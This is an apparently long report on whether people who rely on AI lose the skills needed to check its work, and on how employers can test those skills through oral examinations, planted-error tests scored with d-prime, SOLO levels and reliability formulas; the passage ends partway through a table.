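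*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish colonoscopy study. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes an experiment that could settle the question. An organization would introduce an AI checking tool to its teams in random order and regularly test everyone without it. Because some teams would have used the tool for longer than others at any given time, its effect could be distinguished from that of a change affecting all the teams at once, such as a heavier workload.

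### Pilots who fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for far longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, where sometimes the autopilot flew the aircraft and sometimes the pilots did. In the hardest condition, the pilots flew by hand from "raw data", the basic instrument readings, without the computer's steering guidance. The researchers counted how often the pilots strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course, and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew.

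*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes pilots who flew with automation and could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

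The researchers had no earlier results for the same pilots, so they inferred a loss of skill rather than observing it. However, airline pilots have to learn these skills to qualify, which makes it less likely that they never had them. Research in the 1970s found a similar pattern in pilots who took a break from flying.

Pilots do not always keep their hand-flying skill after months of relying on automation. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand from raw data. They measured how far each pilot strayed from the correct path to the runway, which an instrument landing system marks with radio beams. They compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month and leave most of the flying to the automation.

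The long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. Ebbatson and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2010 with pilots of highly automated aircraft, who flew a demanding task by hand. An examiner judged that a substantial share of them flew poorly. Their performance, especially their control of airspeed, depended on how much they had recently flown by hand and not on their longer-term experience.

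Casner and colleagues' finding that pilots' hand control was mostly intact is compatible with these results, because control can become less precise without becoming dangerous. Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured every deviation from the ideal path and had almost eight times as many pilots.

The two studies that found an effect of recent practice did not randomly assign pilots to fly by hand more or less often. Long-haul pilots also make fewer landings because their flights are longer, which would reduce their practice even in an aircraft with little automation. The results are better evidence that lack of practice harms skill than that automation harms it in some other way. For an employer, twenty years in a profession does not guarantee that someone can still do the work unaided, and when they last did so is a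 better clue.

### From the cockpit to AI oversight

The tasks that gave the 747 pilots trouble resemble those of someone overseeing AI. A manager supervising an AI agent that builds a sales forecast must keep track of what the agent has done, notice when a data source has failed and decide whether the next step makes sense, but does not need to type the formulas. If thinking skills fade faster than manual ones, people who supervise AI could lose the more important part of their skill first. A manager who can still build a small spreadsheet unaided may then wrongly conclude that their skills are intact.

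The evidence from pilots partly supports Bainbridge's account of industrial operators. She expected both their handling of the plant and their knowledge of it to fade, and the pilot evidence is stronger for the loss of knowledge. The comparison with office work is limited, though, because most managers can stop the agent and look up what they have forgotten.

Thinking skills are also easier to examine by questioning than perceptual skills. An examiner can describe a half-finished forecast, mention an odd result and ask what might have gone wrong. Questioning would have been much less useful in the Polish clinics, because a doctor can describe an adenoma accurately and still miss one on the screen. When oversight depends on spotting something, an employer needs a record of what people spot.

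### Following AI users over time

Studies that follow users of generative AI for months have mostly asked them about their work and rarely tested their skill. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months for *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026). The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also worked on four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimization problem with several constraints, and said whether they would consult ChatGPT.

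Participants' answers were correct 95% of the time on the easiest problem and 48% on the hardest, where their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. This result is worrying for anyone who relies on users to check AI's work, but it isn't evidence of skill atrophy, because it compares easy and hard problems rather than the first month and the sixth, and participants could use ChatGPT. The study also didn't follow a fixed group. Some people left and others joined between the three surveys, which had 21, 36 and 23 participants. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers did no statistical tests.

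*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional software engineers, most of whom felt they spent less time on development tasks than before. They reported the steepest decline in time spent writing code, and the study describes a shift from creating work to verifying it. If the engineers are right, they are getting less of the practice that kept pilots' skills sharp. But the study recorded their perceptions and did not test whether they had become worse at their work.

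Asking people whether their skills have faded is not a reliable way to measure the loss. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that professionals may not know how much skill they have lost, and that they often play it down to make a good impression. The study therefore asked writers what they did to maintain their skills, which is easier to report but still doesn't measure ability. People can also overestimate their loss. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in an American survey worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI, but some of those who worry may have lost none.

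*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to test people repeatedly. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged news items, discussed them with an AI and judged them again. Their accuracy at telling true news from false before the AI helped was 6.8 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The participants clearly did not gain much skill from the AI, but it is uncertain whether they lost any. Another 38 people signed up but did not complete all the sessions.

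### Taking the AI away in experiments

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of AI from other changes, but most last much less than several months. Liu and colleagues ran randomized experiments with 1,222 people for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In one, some participants had an AI assistant while they worked through 12 fraction problems, and then everyone was given three more to solve alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three and skipped 20%, doing worse than the comparison group on both measures.

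People do not forget how to work with fractions in ten or fifteen minutes, so the higher skip rate suggests that they had become less willing to try. This also supports the more charitable reading of the Polish results. However, the true effect may be smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded people who could not solve basic fraction problems, but some participants in the AI group could have passed this check by submitting the AI's answers. More people also seem to have dropped out of the comparison group, and they may have been the weaker participants.

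*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. In the last phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. Participants also did systematically better with AI than they did afterwards without it, so an employer who judges employees by their assisted work is likely to overestimate their unaided skill.

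The design of an AI can affect whether people lose unaided skill after using it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), an overview of this research, describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school mathematics students with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse afterwards without it. A version designed to tutor students largely avoided this harm. The overview also describes a study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it and the researchers detected no later loss of skill.

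Most of these experiments tested how well people learned something or how hard they tried. None took AI away from experienced professionals who had relied on it for months. Of the studies described here, Pedersen and colleagues' trial comes closest, and it found no significant loss of skill.

### The case that lost skill matters little

There is a good argument that employers should care about how well people perform with their tools, not how well they perform alone. Zhou summarizes an analysis of 44 randomized trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors who used AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors who didn't. If this gain holds up in practice, a patient is better off with a doctor who uses AI every time, even if that doctor has become worse at working without it.

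The gains are less certain in everyday practice. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried an AI system for three months, found no improvement and stopped using it. Even a very useful AI system is sometimes unavailable. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, says doctors would have to rely on their own skills during cyberattacks and IT failures.

Research on earlier technologies also offers some reassurance. Margondai and colleagues cite two analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite Benge and Scullin's analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This does not prove that technology protects the mind, because people whose memory is failing may stop using computers. It also concerns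 general cognitive health, not a professional skill such as reading a scan. Dahmani and Bohbot, however, found that people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years.

Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether generative AI will affect skills as calculators did. A student with a calculator still decides what to calculate, whereas an AI assistant can take over the reasoning as well. They treat this as a hypothesis with early and limited support, which is fair given the colonoscopy evidence. Calculators are also more dependable than AI assistants, which matters for oversight. Hardly anyone needs to check a calculator's arithmetic, so losing the ability to do long division does little harm. An AI assistant still makes mistakes that someone has to catch, and catching them often takes the skill that the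 assistant has replaced.

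## Choosing what to ask

Which questions are useful depends on the mistakes the overseer is supposed to catch, so an examiner can list those mistakes first. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, by Li Gan and Eric Gan, starts similarly, with the recommendation that an organization testing its human checkers specify the type of error, when someone has to notice it, and what information they will have then.

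For example, an examiner can test whether a manager could tell that a data source had failed in an AI-written sales forecast by asking what would look odd in the forecast if the northern stores' figures had stopped arriving in March. Asking how the forecast works in general would not show this. The manager should also notice when the AI has mistaken one large order for a trend, so the examiner can ask which months account for the predicted growth and what happened in them.

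### Questions about people's own work

Programming teachers studied this kind of questioning before AI assistants became common. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva, 2021) proposed software that would question students about programs they had just written. A student's program can pass every test even if the student copied part of it or changed it at random until it worked.

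They based their questions on the Block Model, which divides knowledge of a program into its text, what happens when it runs, and what its parts are for. One of their examples is a short program that finds the alphabetically first letter in a word. It compares the word's first letter with the earliest letter in the rest of the word, which it finds by repeating the procedure on those remaining letters. An examiner could test knowledge of the text by asking which function calls itself. To test knowledge of what happens when the program runs, the examiner could ask which letter it stores for "the rest" in the second round if the word is ACDC. The answer is C, because by then the program has set the A aside and is comparing the first C with the earliest letter in DC. To test knowledge of purpose, the examiner could ask what a particular condition is for.

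The same division works for a business report. An examiner can ask where a figure comes from, how the total would change if one region were left out, and why the report includes a particular table. Software can easily mark answers about text and execution, but most questions about purpose are open-ended, so it helps to have a human examiner who can follow up.

Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, gave handwritten questions to working adults who took an online programming course in Finland in late 2020. About a third of the students struggled to explain code they had just submitted. In the first exercise, 95% of 82 students could name the two inputs of their function, but only 67% could say where the values came from when they tested it. Students could name the inputs just by looking at the code, but they had to know how the program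 runs to trace the values.

The answers also predicted later performance to some extent. Among students whose first program passed every test, the 45 who answered all the questions correctly earned a median of 98% of the points in the next four chapters. The 27 who got at least one wrong earned a median of 50%. Students with more programming experience answered better, which may explain part of the gap. After the second exercise, the medians were 86% and 71%, a difference that could be due to chance.

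Those later questions were more open-ended, and the researchers often could not tell whether a student had misunderstood the code or just expressed themselves badly. One student wrote that a "printed value can't be accessed", which is wrong as written but may be a clumsy version of a correct idea. Many of the students were not native English speakers. In an oral examination, the examiner could ask what the student meant.

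Later research found similar weaknesses. In *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (2023), 27% of 291 students wrongly answered at least one automatically generated question about their own program. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) cites research in which students starting their second programming course failed simple questions about as often as complete beginners. Many people could not fully explain their own working programs even before they had AI, so an employer should not assume that a wrong answer means the candidate relied too much on it.

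Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva also warn that questions draw attention to whatever they cover and away from everything else. If an examiner always asks about data sources, employees will study the data sources and may neglect the assumptions.

### What a memorized explanation can answer

A candidate can ask an AI assistant to explain a piece of work before the examination and memorize the explanation. At a workshop described by Akbar, Challen and colleagues (2026) in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?*, some computing teachers said they had seen students do well in oral examinations by studying AI-written work that the students lacked the skill to produce. The teachers recommended that examiners also ask the candidate to change the work live, or at least to explain how they would meet a new requirement. These are accounts from experienced teachers, and nobody measured how often rehearsal succeeds.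 *The Conversational Exam* (2026) argues that students who must code live and explain what they are doing cannot fake it by memorizing, which is more plausible for the coding than for the explanation.

The easiest question to prepare for is why a part works, since an AI can supply a fluent reason for every part. A memorized explanation will often also satisfy a request for more detail, but it is less useful when the examiner asks how one particular assumption supports the result. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, suggests asking students exactly where a proof uses one of its hypotheses, and for an example showing that the theorem fails without it. An examiner could similarly ask an analyst which conclusions would no longer hold if the survey respondents were not typical customers.

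Asking **what would happen if something changed** makes the candidate reason about a version of the work that the explanation did not cover. The change should be specific and a little unexpected, because a candidate can use AI to prepare for obvious changes. But a poor answer is hard to interpret. Some of the teachers in Akbar and colleagues' workshop had seen students break down on such questions even when they had done the work themselves. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, prediction questions were also the only type on which people who had used an AI agent did not do reliably worse. An examiner could start with a small change that has a definite answer before moving to a larger one.

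Asking candidates to **defend a choice against an alternative** is a harder test when the examiner picks the alternative. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out that AI is increasingly able to compare approaches and diagnose flaws, so a written comparison may reflect the AI's ability rather than the candidate's. A candidate can memorize the advantages of the chosen method over its usual rivals, but will find it harder to respond if the examiner argues for one of those rivals or asks whether they would make the same choice with a tenth of the data.

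**Restating the work in another form** shows whether someone knows the idea apart from its original wording. Glickenstein credits the mathematician Mac Hyman with this suggestion, and Hyman's examples include a graph, different notation and a plain-language explanation. An AI can write the plain-language version in advance, so it is better for the examiner to choose the form during the examination. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) describes a related task from programming research, in which people suggest a name for an unnamed function. A good name requires knowing what the whole function does. However, a person can restate a faulty analysis accurately without noticing the fault.

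**Finding and repairing a fault** is closest to an overseer's job. Glickenstein proposes that examiners show students a plausible but false proof and ask them to evaluate it. In a similar question from one of his written examinations, a student claims that if a sequence of curves approaches a limit at every point, and the areas under the curves approach the area under the limit, then the curves must approach the limit uniformly, meaning the largest gap between curve and limit shrinks to zero.

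The curves x, x², x³ and so on, between 0 and 1, show that the claim is false. At every point below 1 their values approach zero, and so do the areas under them. But for every power, some point just below 1 still has a value above one half, so the largest distance between the curve and its limit doesn't shrink to zero. The candidate must then state a similar theorem that is true. One option is the converse, that if curves approach their limit uniformly on this interval, the areas under them approach the area under the limit.

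A student could have memorized this counterexample, which is in many textbooks, so the examiner can ask for another in which the gap stays open near the middle of the interval. Memorizing a correct version of the work also helps people spot a change to it, as Oertel and colleagues' participants did with their own code. To test judgment rather than memory, the examiner should put the fault in work the candidate has never seen.

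### The SOLO scale

Two candidates can both answer correctly but show very different amounts of understanding. John Biggs and Kevin Collis published a scale for this in 1982, the Structure of Observed Learning Outcomes (SOLO). *ToST* (2026), a paper on AI tutoring, describes its five levels roughly as follows.

| Level | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| Prestructural | Little or nothing relevant |
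| Unistructural | One relevant point |
| Multistructural | Several relevant points, but no connection between them |
| Relational | Points connected into a coherent explanation |
| Extended abstract | A principle that also applies beyond the case at hand |

*Not seeing the forest for the trees* (2006) first applied the SOLO scale to how beginners read code. *Explaining Code with a Purpose* (2024) uses a version in which a correct line-by-line description is multistructural, and an answer must explain the code's overall purpose to count as relational.

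Some people may describe code line by line only because they misunderstood the question. But in *Going SOLO to assess novice programmers*, a study of 120 examination scripts, many students still gave these multistructural answers after the researchers made the instruction clearer. Students were also fairly consistent in the level they reached, which suggests that the level depends partly on the person as well as the question. An oral examiner can settle doubtful cases by asking what the lines achieve together.

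An answer's level is separate from its accuracy, since a candidate can connect everything into a coherent account that is wrong. *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (2025) describes a version of the scale with an extra category for relational answers that contain errors. Examiners testing people who oversee AI should note such errors separately, because a confident, coherent mistake may be more dangerous than an obvious gap.

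A high-level answer also doesn't prove that the understanding is the candidate's own. *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Codex, an early AI programming model, gave multistructural explanations when asked for step-by-step ones, but could also produce relational explanations. A candidate who memorizes a good AI explanation may therefore give a relational answer to the opening question. The scale is more informative for questions the candidate could not have prepared for.

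Few people reach the top level without prompting. *ToST* leaves that level out of its evaluation because students rarely show it in short tutoring conversations. An examiner who wants to see it has to prompt for it, for instance by asking where else the same problem might occur.

### A worked example

A shop's AI assistant has written this invented analysis, and a marketing manager has to approve it:

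*Last month we emailed a discount code to all 10,000 registered customers. The 4,000 who opened the email spent an average of $60 during the month, and the 6,000 who did not open it spent $40. The email therefore raised spending by $20 for each customer who opened it, or $80,000 in total. If everyone opens next month's email, we will earn a further $120,000.*

The arithmetic is correct. The main error is assuming that customers who opened the email and those who ignored it would have spent the same without it, when regular customers are probably more likely to open it. The manager should also catch the error in the prediction for next month, which assumes that people who ignored the email would respond to it as strongly as those who opened it. The examiner can write four questions with those errors in mind.

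| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the analysis need the $40 figure? | "It's what the other 6,000 spent. You subtract it from $60 to get $20, then multiply by 4,000." | "It stands in for what the openers would have spent without the email. I don't trust it, because our regulars open more emails." |
| Suppose the openers had spent $55 the month before, and the others $40. What happens to the $80,000? | "Nothing. The openers still spent $20 more than the others." | "They were already $15 ahead, so only $5 of the gap is new. That makes it about $20,000, if nothing else changed." |
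| Why compare these groups instead of leaving some customers off the mailing list at random? | "People who opened the email are the ones who saw the offer." | "We'd already emailed everyone. Leaving people out at random would be better, because the groups would be alike on average. I'd do that next time." |
| Suppose the email really did raise openers' spending by $20. Which sentence is still unjustified, and how would you fix it? | "The last one. $120,000 sounds too high, so I'd ask the AI to check it." | "The last one. People who ignored the email may not want the discount. I'd cut the sentence until we've tested a new email on some of them." |

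The weak answer to the first question is multistructural because it gives several correct facts but no reason for the comparison. The candidate could have learned it from a summary of the analysis. The weak answer to the second question misses the point, so it is prestructural. The other two weak answers each contain one relevant idea, so they are unistructural. All the strong answers are relational. To elicit an extended abstract answer, the examiner could ask where else the company might make the same mistake. A good candidate might mention the loyalty program, whose members could be spending more only because frequent shoppers are more likely to join.

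Preparation would help with some questions more than others. An AI assistant asked to criticize the analysis would probably mention that the groups differ and might suggest a random comparison. These points would give the candidate strong answers to the first and third questions. But the second question uses figures the candidate has not seen, so they must apply the criticism to answer it.

### Planted errors

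The most direct way to test whether people catch errors is to plant some. The examiner takes work that experts have verified, puts mistakes into some of it, and asks the candidate which pieces are faulty. Gan and Gan note that software testers use planted faults and that nuclear reactor operators practice on simulated emergencies.

Rejecting a faulty piece is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of faulty pieces that the candidate rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound pieces. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the two:

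d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its center, so z(50%) is 0. 5% lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the center, so z(5%) is −1.645.

The formula assumes that the reviewer finds each piece of work suspicious to some degree, and that these levels of suspicion form two bell curves of equal width, one for sound work and another, centered higher, for faulty work. The reviewer rejects anything above some threshold. A more cautious reviewer sets a lower threshold and so gets more hits and more false alarms, but d′ stays the same because it measures the distance between the curves' centers. If the curves have different widths, the examiner needs a different index.

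Gan and Gan illustrate this with an invented organization whose reviewers sometimes work with an automated checker. Without the checker, they catch 50% of errors and reject 5% of sound work, so d′ is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. With it, they catch 91.1% of errors at the same false-alarm rate, so d′ rises to about 1.348 − (−1.645), or about 2.99.

Hit rates alone can be very misleading, as four invented reviewers show.

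| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 5% | 1.65 |
| Ben | 80% | 21% | 1.65 |
| Carla | 80% | 50% | 0.84 |
| Dev | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Ben catches many more errors than Ana, but only because he rejects more of everything. Carla catches as many as Ben, though she is much worse at telling faulty work from sound work. Dev has the same hit rate as Ana but does no better than chance at telling the two apart. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but would be useless, because they would also reject all the sound work.

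The threshold still matters. An employer may prefer Ben to Ana if missing an error is much worse than rechecking sound work. An employer can also set targets for both rates and calculate the d′ they require. For example, catching 90% of errors with 5% false alarms requires a d′ of about 2.93.

Testing people with and without an AI checker can also show how well they use it. If the two sources of evidence are independent, their combined d′ is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ scores. In Gan and Gan's example, the reviewers score 1.645 and the checker scores 2.5, so the combined score is √(1.645² + 2.5²) ≈ 2.99. If people with the checker score lower than this, they may be deferring to it where they should use their own judgment. The shortfall could also mean that the checker's evidence overlaps with theirs, or that it gives only a pass or fail where a graded score would be more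 informative.

### How many cases a test needs

Measuring d′ takes far more cases than a viva has time for. Gan and Gan calculate that testing the reviewers without the checker on 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would leave a standard error of about 0.25. The true value could easily be half a point higher or lower than the estimate of 1.645. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, that range extends from catching about a third of errors to catching about two-thirds. The test would still show that the reviewers fall well short of 2.93, but it would be too imprecise to detect a small decline from one test to the next.

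If each case took five minutes, the 200 cases would take almost 17 hours. A short viva might have time for five faulty and five sound pieces. For that number, the same formula gives a standard error of about 1.1, which is too large to distinguish a poor reviewer from an excellent one. The formula is also unreliable for so few cases. A candidate who raised no false alarms would not have a finite score, since z(0%) is minus infinity.

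One or two planted errors make useful questions in a viva because the examiner can see how the candidate searches for them, whether they can explain why an error matters, and whether their fix works. But finding or missing a single error is weak evidence of how good a reviewer the candidate is.

An employer could measure detection by planting errors in routine reviews over several months. This would also test people when they are not expecting an examination, which matters for automation bias. If a team average is enough, the employer could instead combine the results of a whole team. Whoever plants the errors must keep a record of them and remove them before anyone relies on the work. Extra sound cases are especially useful, because at a low false-alarm rate most of the uncertainty comes from them. With 400 sound cases and 100 faulty ones, the standard error falls to 0.16. However, someone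 has to verify independently that the sound cases are sound, or the employer may count a correctly detected error as a false alarm.

Planted errors only measure how well people detect the kinds of error that were planted. A reviewer who finds every wrong total may still miss a comparison between dissimilar groups. Errors that are easy to plant, such as a changed number, may also differ from the ones an AI makes. Gan and Gan therefore recommend planting the types of error that the organization requires its reviewers to catch. The organization can draw these from mistakes found in the assistant's actual work, and should update them when a new model makes different ones.

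## Conducting and marking the examination

An examination with good questions can still be unfair. The marketing manager who has to approve the email analysis might pass with one examiner and fail with another, or explain this analysis well and the next one badly. Most research on these problems comes from medicine, where oral examinations help decide who may practice. Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues (2026) reviewed 102 studies from medicine and related fields in *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*. Two-thirds of the studies reported differences between examiners as a problem, and 41% reported candidates' stress and anxiety. The candidates were mostly students and trainee doctors, and about half the studies had small samples, so the results may not fully apply to an office.

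### Notice and preparation

The employer should tell candidates in advance what the examination will cover, how long it will last and how the examiners will mark it. Clarke and Pearson (2026), in *Process and Product*, also recommend sample questions and a chance to practice. They distinguish a product viva, about the finished work, from a process viva, about how the person developed it. The examiner in a product viva would ask the marketing manager whether the email really raised spending, while the examiner in a process viva would ask what the manager told the AI assistant to do, which figures they checked and what they changed. Clarke and Pearson consider process vivas harder to standardize. Process vivas are also weaker evidence of oversight, because a manager can describe a careful process and still have missed the main error.

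*Fairness as an Ethical Imperative in Dental Assessment* reports a survey of 368 German dental students, who wanted examiners to define what candidates must be able to do to pass. The students rated this even more highly than structured questions.

Practice seems to help, though the evidence is thin. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report that pass rates rose from 75% to 100% over repeated assessments. They also report a comparison in which 89% of candidates who took mock examinations passed, against 86% nationally. These candidates may have learned more about the subject or got used to the format. An employer should welcome both, as long as everyone gets the same practice and it uses different work from the examination. An examination announced in advance won't show how closely the manager usually reads, which planted errors test better.

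Anxiety can make a capable person look ignorant. HERDSA's *Interactive orals at scale*, an account by teachers at the University of Queensland, reports that some students were visibly nervous and that most had never taken an oral assessment. Practice and a predictable opening help many people, but some need a different arrangement. Clarke and Pearson cite the case of Natasha Abrahart, a University of Bristol student with severe social anxiety who took her own life in 2018. The courts later found that the university had failed to adjust its oral assessments for her. An employer should ask every candidate about adjustments when it announces the examination, so that nobody has to raise the subject first.

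### The room and permitted materials

The examiner has to decide what candidates may look at. The experiments with programmers suggested that this choice affects what the examination measures. Someone who oversees AI work normally has it in front of them, so it makes sense to give candidates a clean copy of the analysis and its data. Private notes are riskier because a candidate could read out an explanation that an AI assistant wrote. Candidates should not have access to the assistant during the examination.

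Pen and paper are useful because some candidates can sketch a relationship more easily than they can describe it. All candidates should have the same materials and the same amount of time to use them.

### The opening question and follow-ups

The University of Sydney's *Tell me what you learned* describes one-on-one examinations of 10 to 15 minutes in courses on managing people. Students first present recommendations they have prepared, which lets nervous students gather their thoughts. The examiner then asks follow-up questions from a bank. The marketing manager could similarly begin with two minutes on what the analysis concludes and whether the company should act on it. This speech should earn few or no marks, because an AI assistant could write it.

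In another Sydney course, the examiner asks at least one question about a point the student raised and another about a related idea the student did not mention. The second question is especially useful for checking oversight, because a manager who talks only about the arithmetic may be avoiding the comparison between people who opened the email and people who ignored it.

Examiners who make up all their questions on the spot tend to ask poor ones. Sabqat, Ain and Khan (2026), in *Validity and Reliability of SCOPE (Structured Comprehensive Oral Problem-based Examination)*, cite research that about two-thirds of the questions in unstructured vivas test simple recall. *Inter-examiner reliability of the clinical parts of MRCPsych part II examinations*, a study of British psychiatry examinations, warns that examiners may concentrate on their pet interests, and extends its concerns to PhD vivas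 and job interviews. Even experienced examiners may not probe far enough. Staudenmann, Waldner and colleagues (2023), in *Medical specialty certification exams studied according to the Ottawa Quality Criteria*, describe a study by Simpson and colleagues of the oral examination for British general practitioners, which was meant to assess professional values. Few examiners encouraged candidates to justify their views.

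A complete script can take too long to get through. In *Reliability of a viva assessment of clinical reasoning* (Vaughan, Orrock and Grace, 2017), examiners had ten minutes to ask twelve questions about each patient case, and several had trouble finishing. A script also leaves little time to follow up on vague answers, which is the main reason to examine someone aloud. But *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, notes that unscripted follow-up questions are hard to standardize because they depend on both the examiner and the candidate's answer.

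A reasonable compromise is to ask everyone the same three or four core questions and let the examiner choose the follow-ups. Each follow-up should help the examiner place the answer on the marking scale. If the manager says that the two groups of customers "aren't comparable", the examiner should find out whether the manager can explain why, and whether the difference would raise or lower the $80,000 estimate. Once that is clear, the examiner should move on, because more questions on the same point add little.

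### Prompts

A prompt is anything the examiner says to help a candidate who is stuck. Cambridge Assessment's *Should oral assessment be used more often* describes British school examinations in which teachers could reword the set questions and add others so that students could achieve something positive. Differences between teachers' prompts became a major issue. A kind examiner can give away the answer without noticing and then give the candidate credit for agreeing.

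Examiners can limit this by agreeing on an order of prompts and noting which ones they use. For the question about why the email analysis needs the $40 figure, the order might be as follows.

| Prompt | Example | Effect on the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | "Why does the analysis need the $40 figure?" | None |
| Reword it | "What could we no longer work out if we deleted the $40?" | None |
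| Point to a place in the work | "Have another look at the sentence about the $20 increase." | The examiner notes the help |
| Supply part of the answer | "Are people who open our emails like people who don't?" | Only what the candidate adds earns credit |

The examiner should wait before using any of these. Ten seconds of silence feels long to the examiner, but the candidate may be working out an answer.

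### Recording

An oral examination leaves no written script for a second examiner to mark. Church, Drake and Harris (2025) point out in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* that a viva's judgments are hard to audit without a full transcript, and that even a transcript leaves out nonverbal factors. The Sydney teachers record every session so that colleagues can check the marking. In Torab-Miandoab and colleagues' review, 18 of the 102 studies used video recordings, for purposes such as independent marking and reducing bias.

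The Queensland teachers found that the sound on recordings had to be good enough for someone to mark the examination again, and that their university had no obvious place to store the files. An employer also has to tell candidates who may listen to the recording and when the company will delete it.

The form of the record affects what a second examiner can judge. Video shows which figure a candidate is pointing at, but also the candidate's age, sex and ethnicity. A transcript hides those, along with accent and hesitations, but someone reading "this one is too high" can't tell which figure the candidate means. The examiner can prevent this by naming the figure aloud.

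### Marking and appeals

Each examiner should mark alone and mark every answer before asking the next core question. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland, lists the errors that this helps to prevent. Examiners can give too much weight to their first impression or to the last thing they heard. They can also let one quality, such as a pleasant manner, influence their judgment of everything else (the halo effect).

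Examiners who confer before marking will appear to agree more than they do. In *Poor inter-rater reliability on mock anesthesia oral examinations*, Jacobsohn, Klock and colleagues had examiners from the American and Canadian certifying bodies mark in isolation, and the examiners' marks agreed poorly. Across the studies in Torab-Miandoab and colleagues' review, agreement between examiners ranged from 0.47 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Agreement improved from 0.49 to 0.82 after training or standardization, but only 28 of the studies reported any examiner training. A simple form of training is for all examiners to mark the same few recordings separately and then discuss where they differed.

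*Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) cites research on clinical examinations in which overall ratings reflected expertise better than detailed checklists did. A candidate can mention many of the points on a checklist without connecting them, so examiners could instead give each answer a level on the SOLO scale and record errors separately.

Examiners should write the most detailed guidance for answers near the pass mark. The medical physics guide cites evidence that examiners easily pick out excellent candidates but have more trouble telling poor candidates from average ones, the distinction an employer most needs. For the email analysis, examiners have to decide beforehand whether to pass a borderline answer, such as one that recognizes that the two groups differ but still defends the $80,000 figure.

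A candidate who appeals should get a second marking from someone who has the recording but not the original marks. If something went wrong during the examination, such as a missing adjustment or a misleading prompt, re-marking the recording will not help, and the candidate needs a new examination with different questions. The Sydney teachers saw fewer appeals after they replaced written assignments with oral ones. This may mean students found the results fairer, but some may have found a spoken examination harder to challenge.

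### How many questions and examiners

Every score contains some luck. In a review for England's examinations regulator, Meadows and Billington set out the usual model, X = T + E, where X is a candidate's score, T is the score they would get without measurement error, and E is the error. Reliability is the share of the variation between candidates' scores that comes from differences in T. It runs from 0, where all the variation comes from error, to 1, where none does. According to van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, examiners often treat 0.80 as the minimum, and a licensing examination needs more.

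Medical schools often divide an examination into stations, short separate tests that usually have their own case and examiner. If one station has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of k comparable stations together:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.4, six stations give 6 × 0.4 / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2.4 / 3 = 0.8.

The improvement comes from errors canceling out. Suppose the variance of scores at one station is 1, of which 0.4 comes from real differences between candidates and 0.6 from error. Adding up six stations makes the real differences six times as large, so their variance grows 36-fold, to 14.4. The errors at different stations are independent, so their variance grows only sixfold, to 3.6. Real differences then account for 14.4 of the total variance of 18, a share of 0.8.

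| Number of stations | If one station has reliability 0.4 | If one station has reliability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
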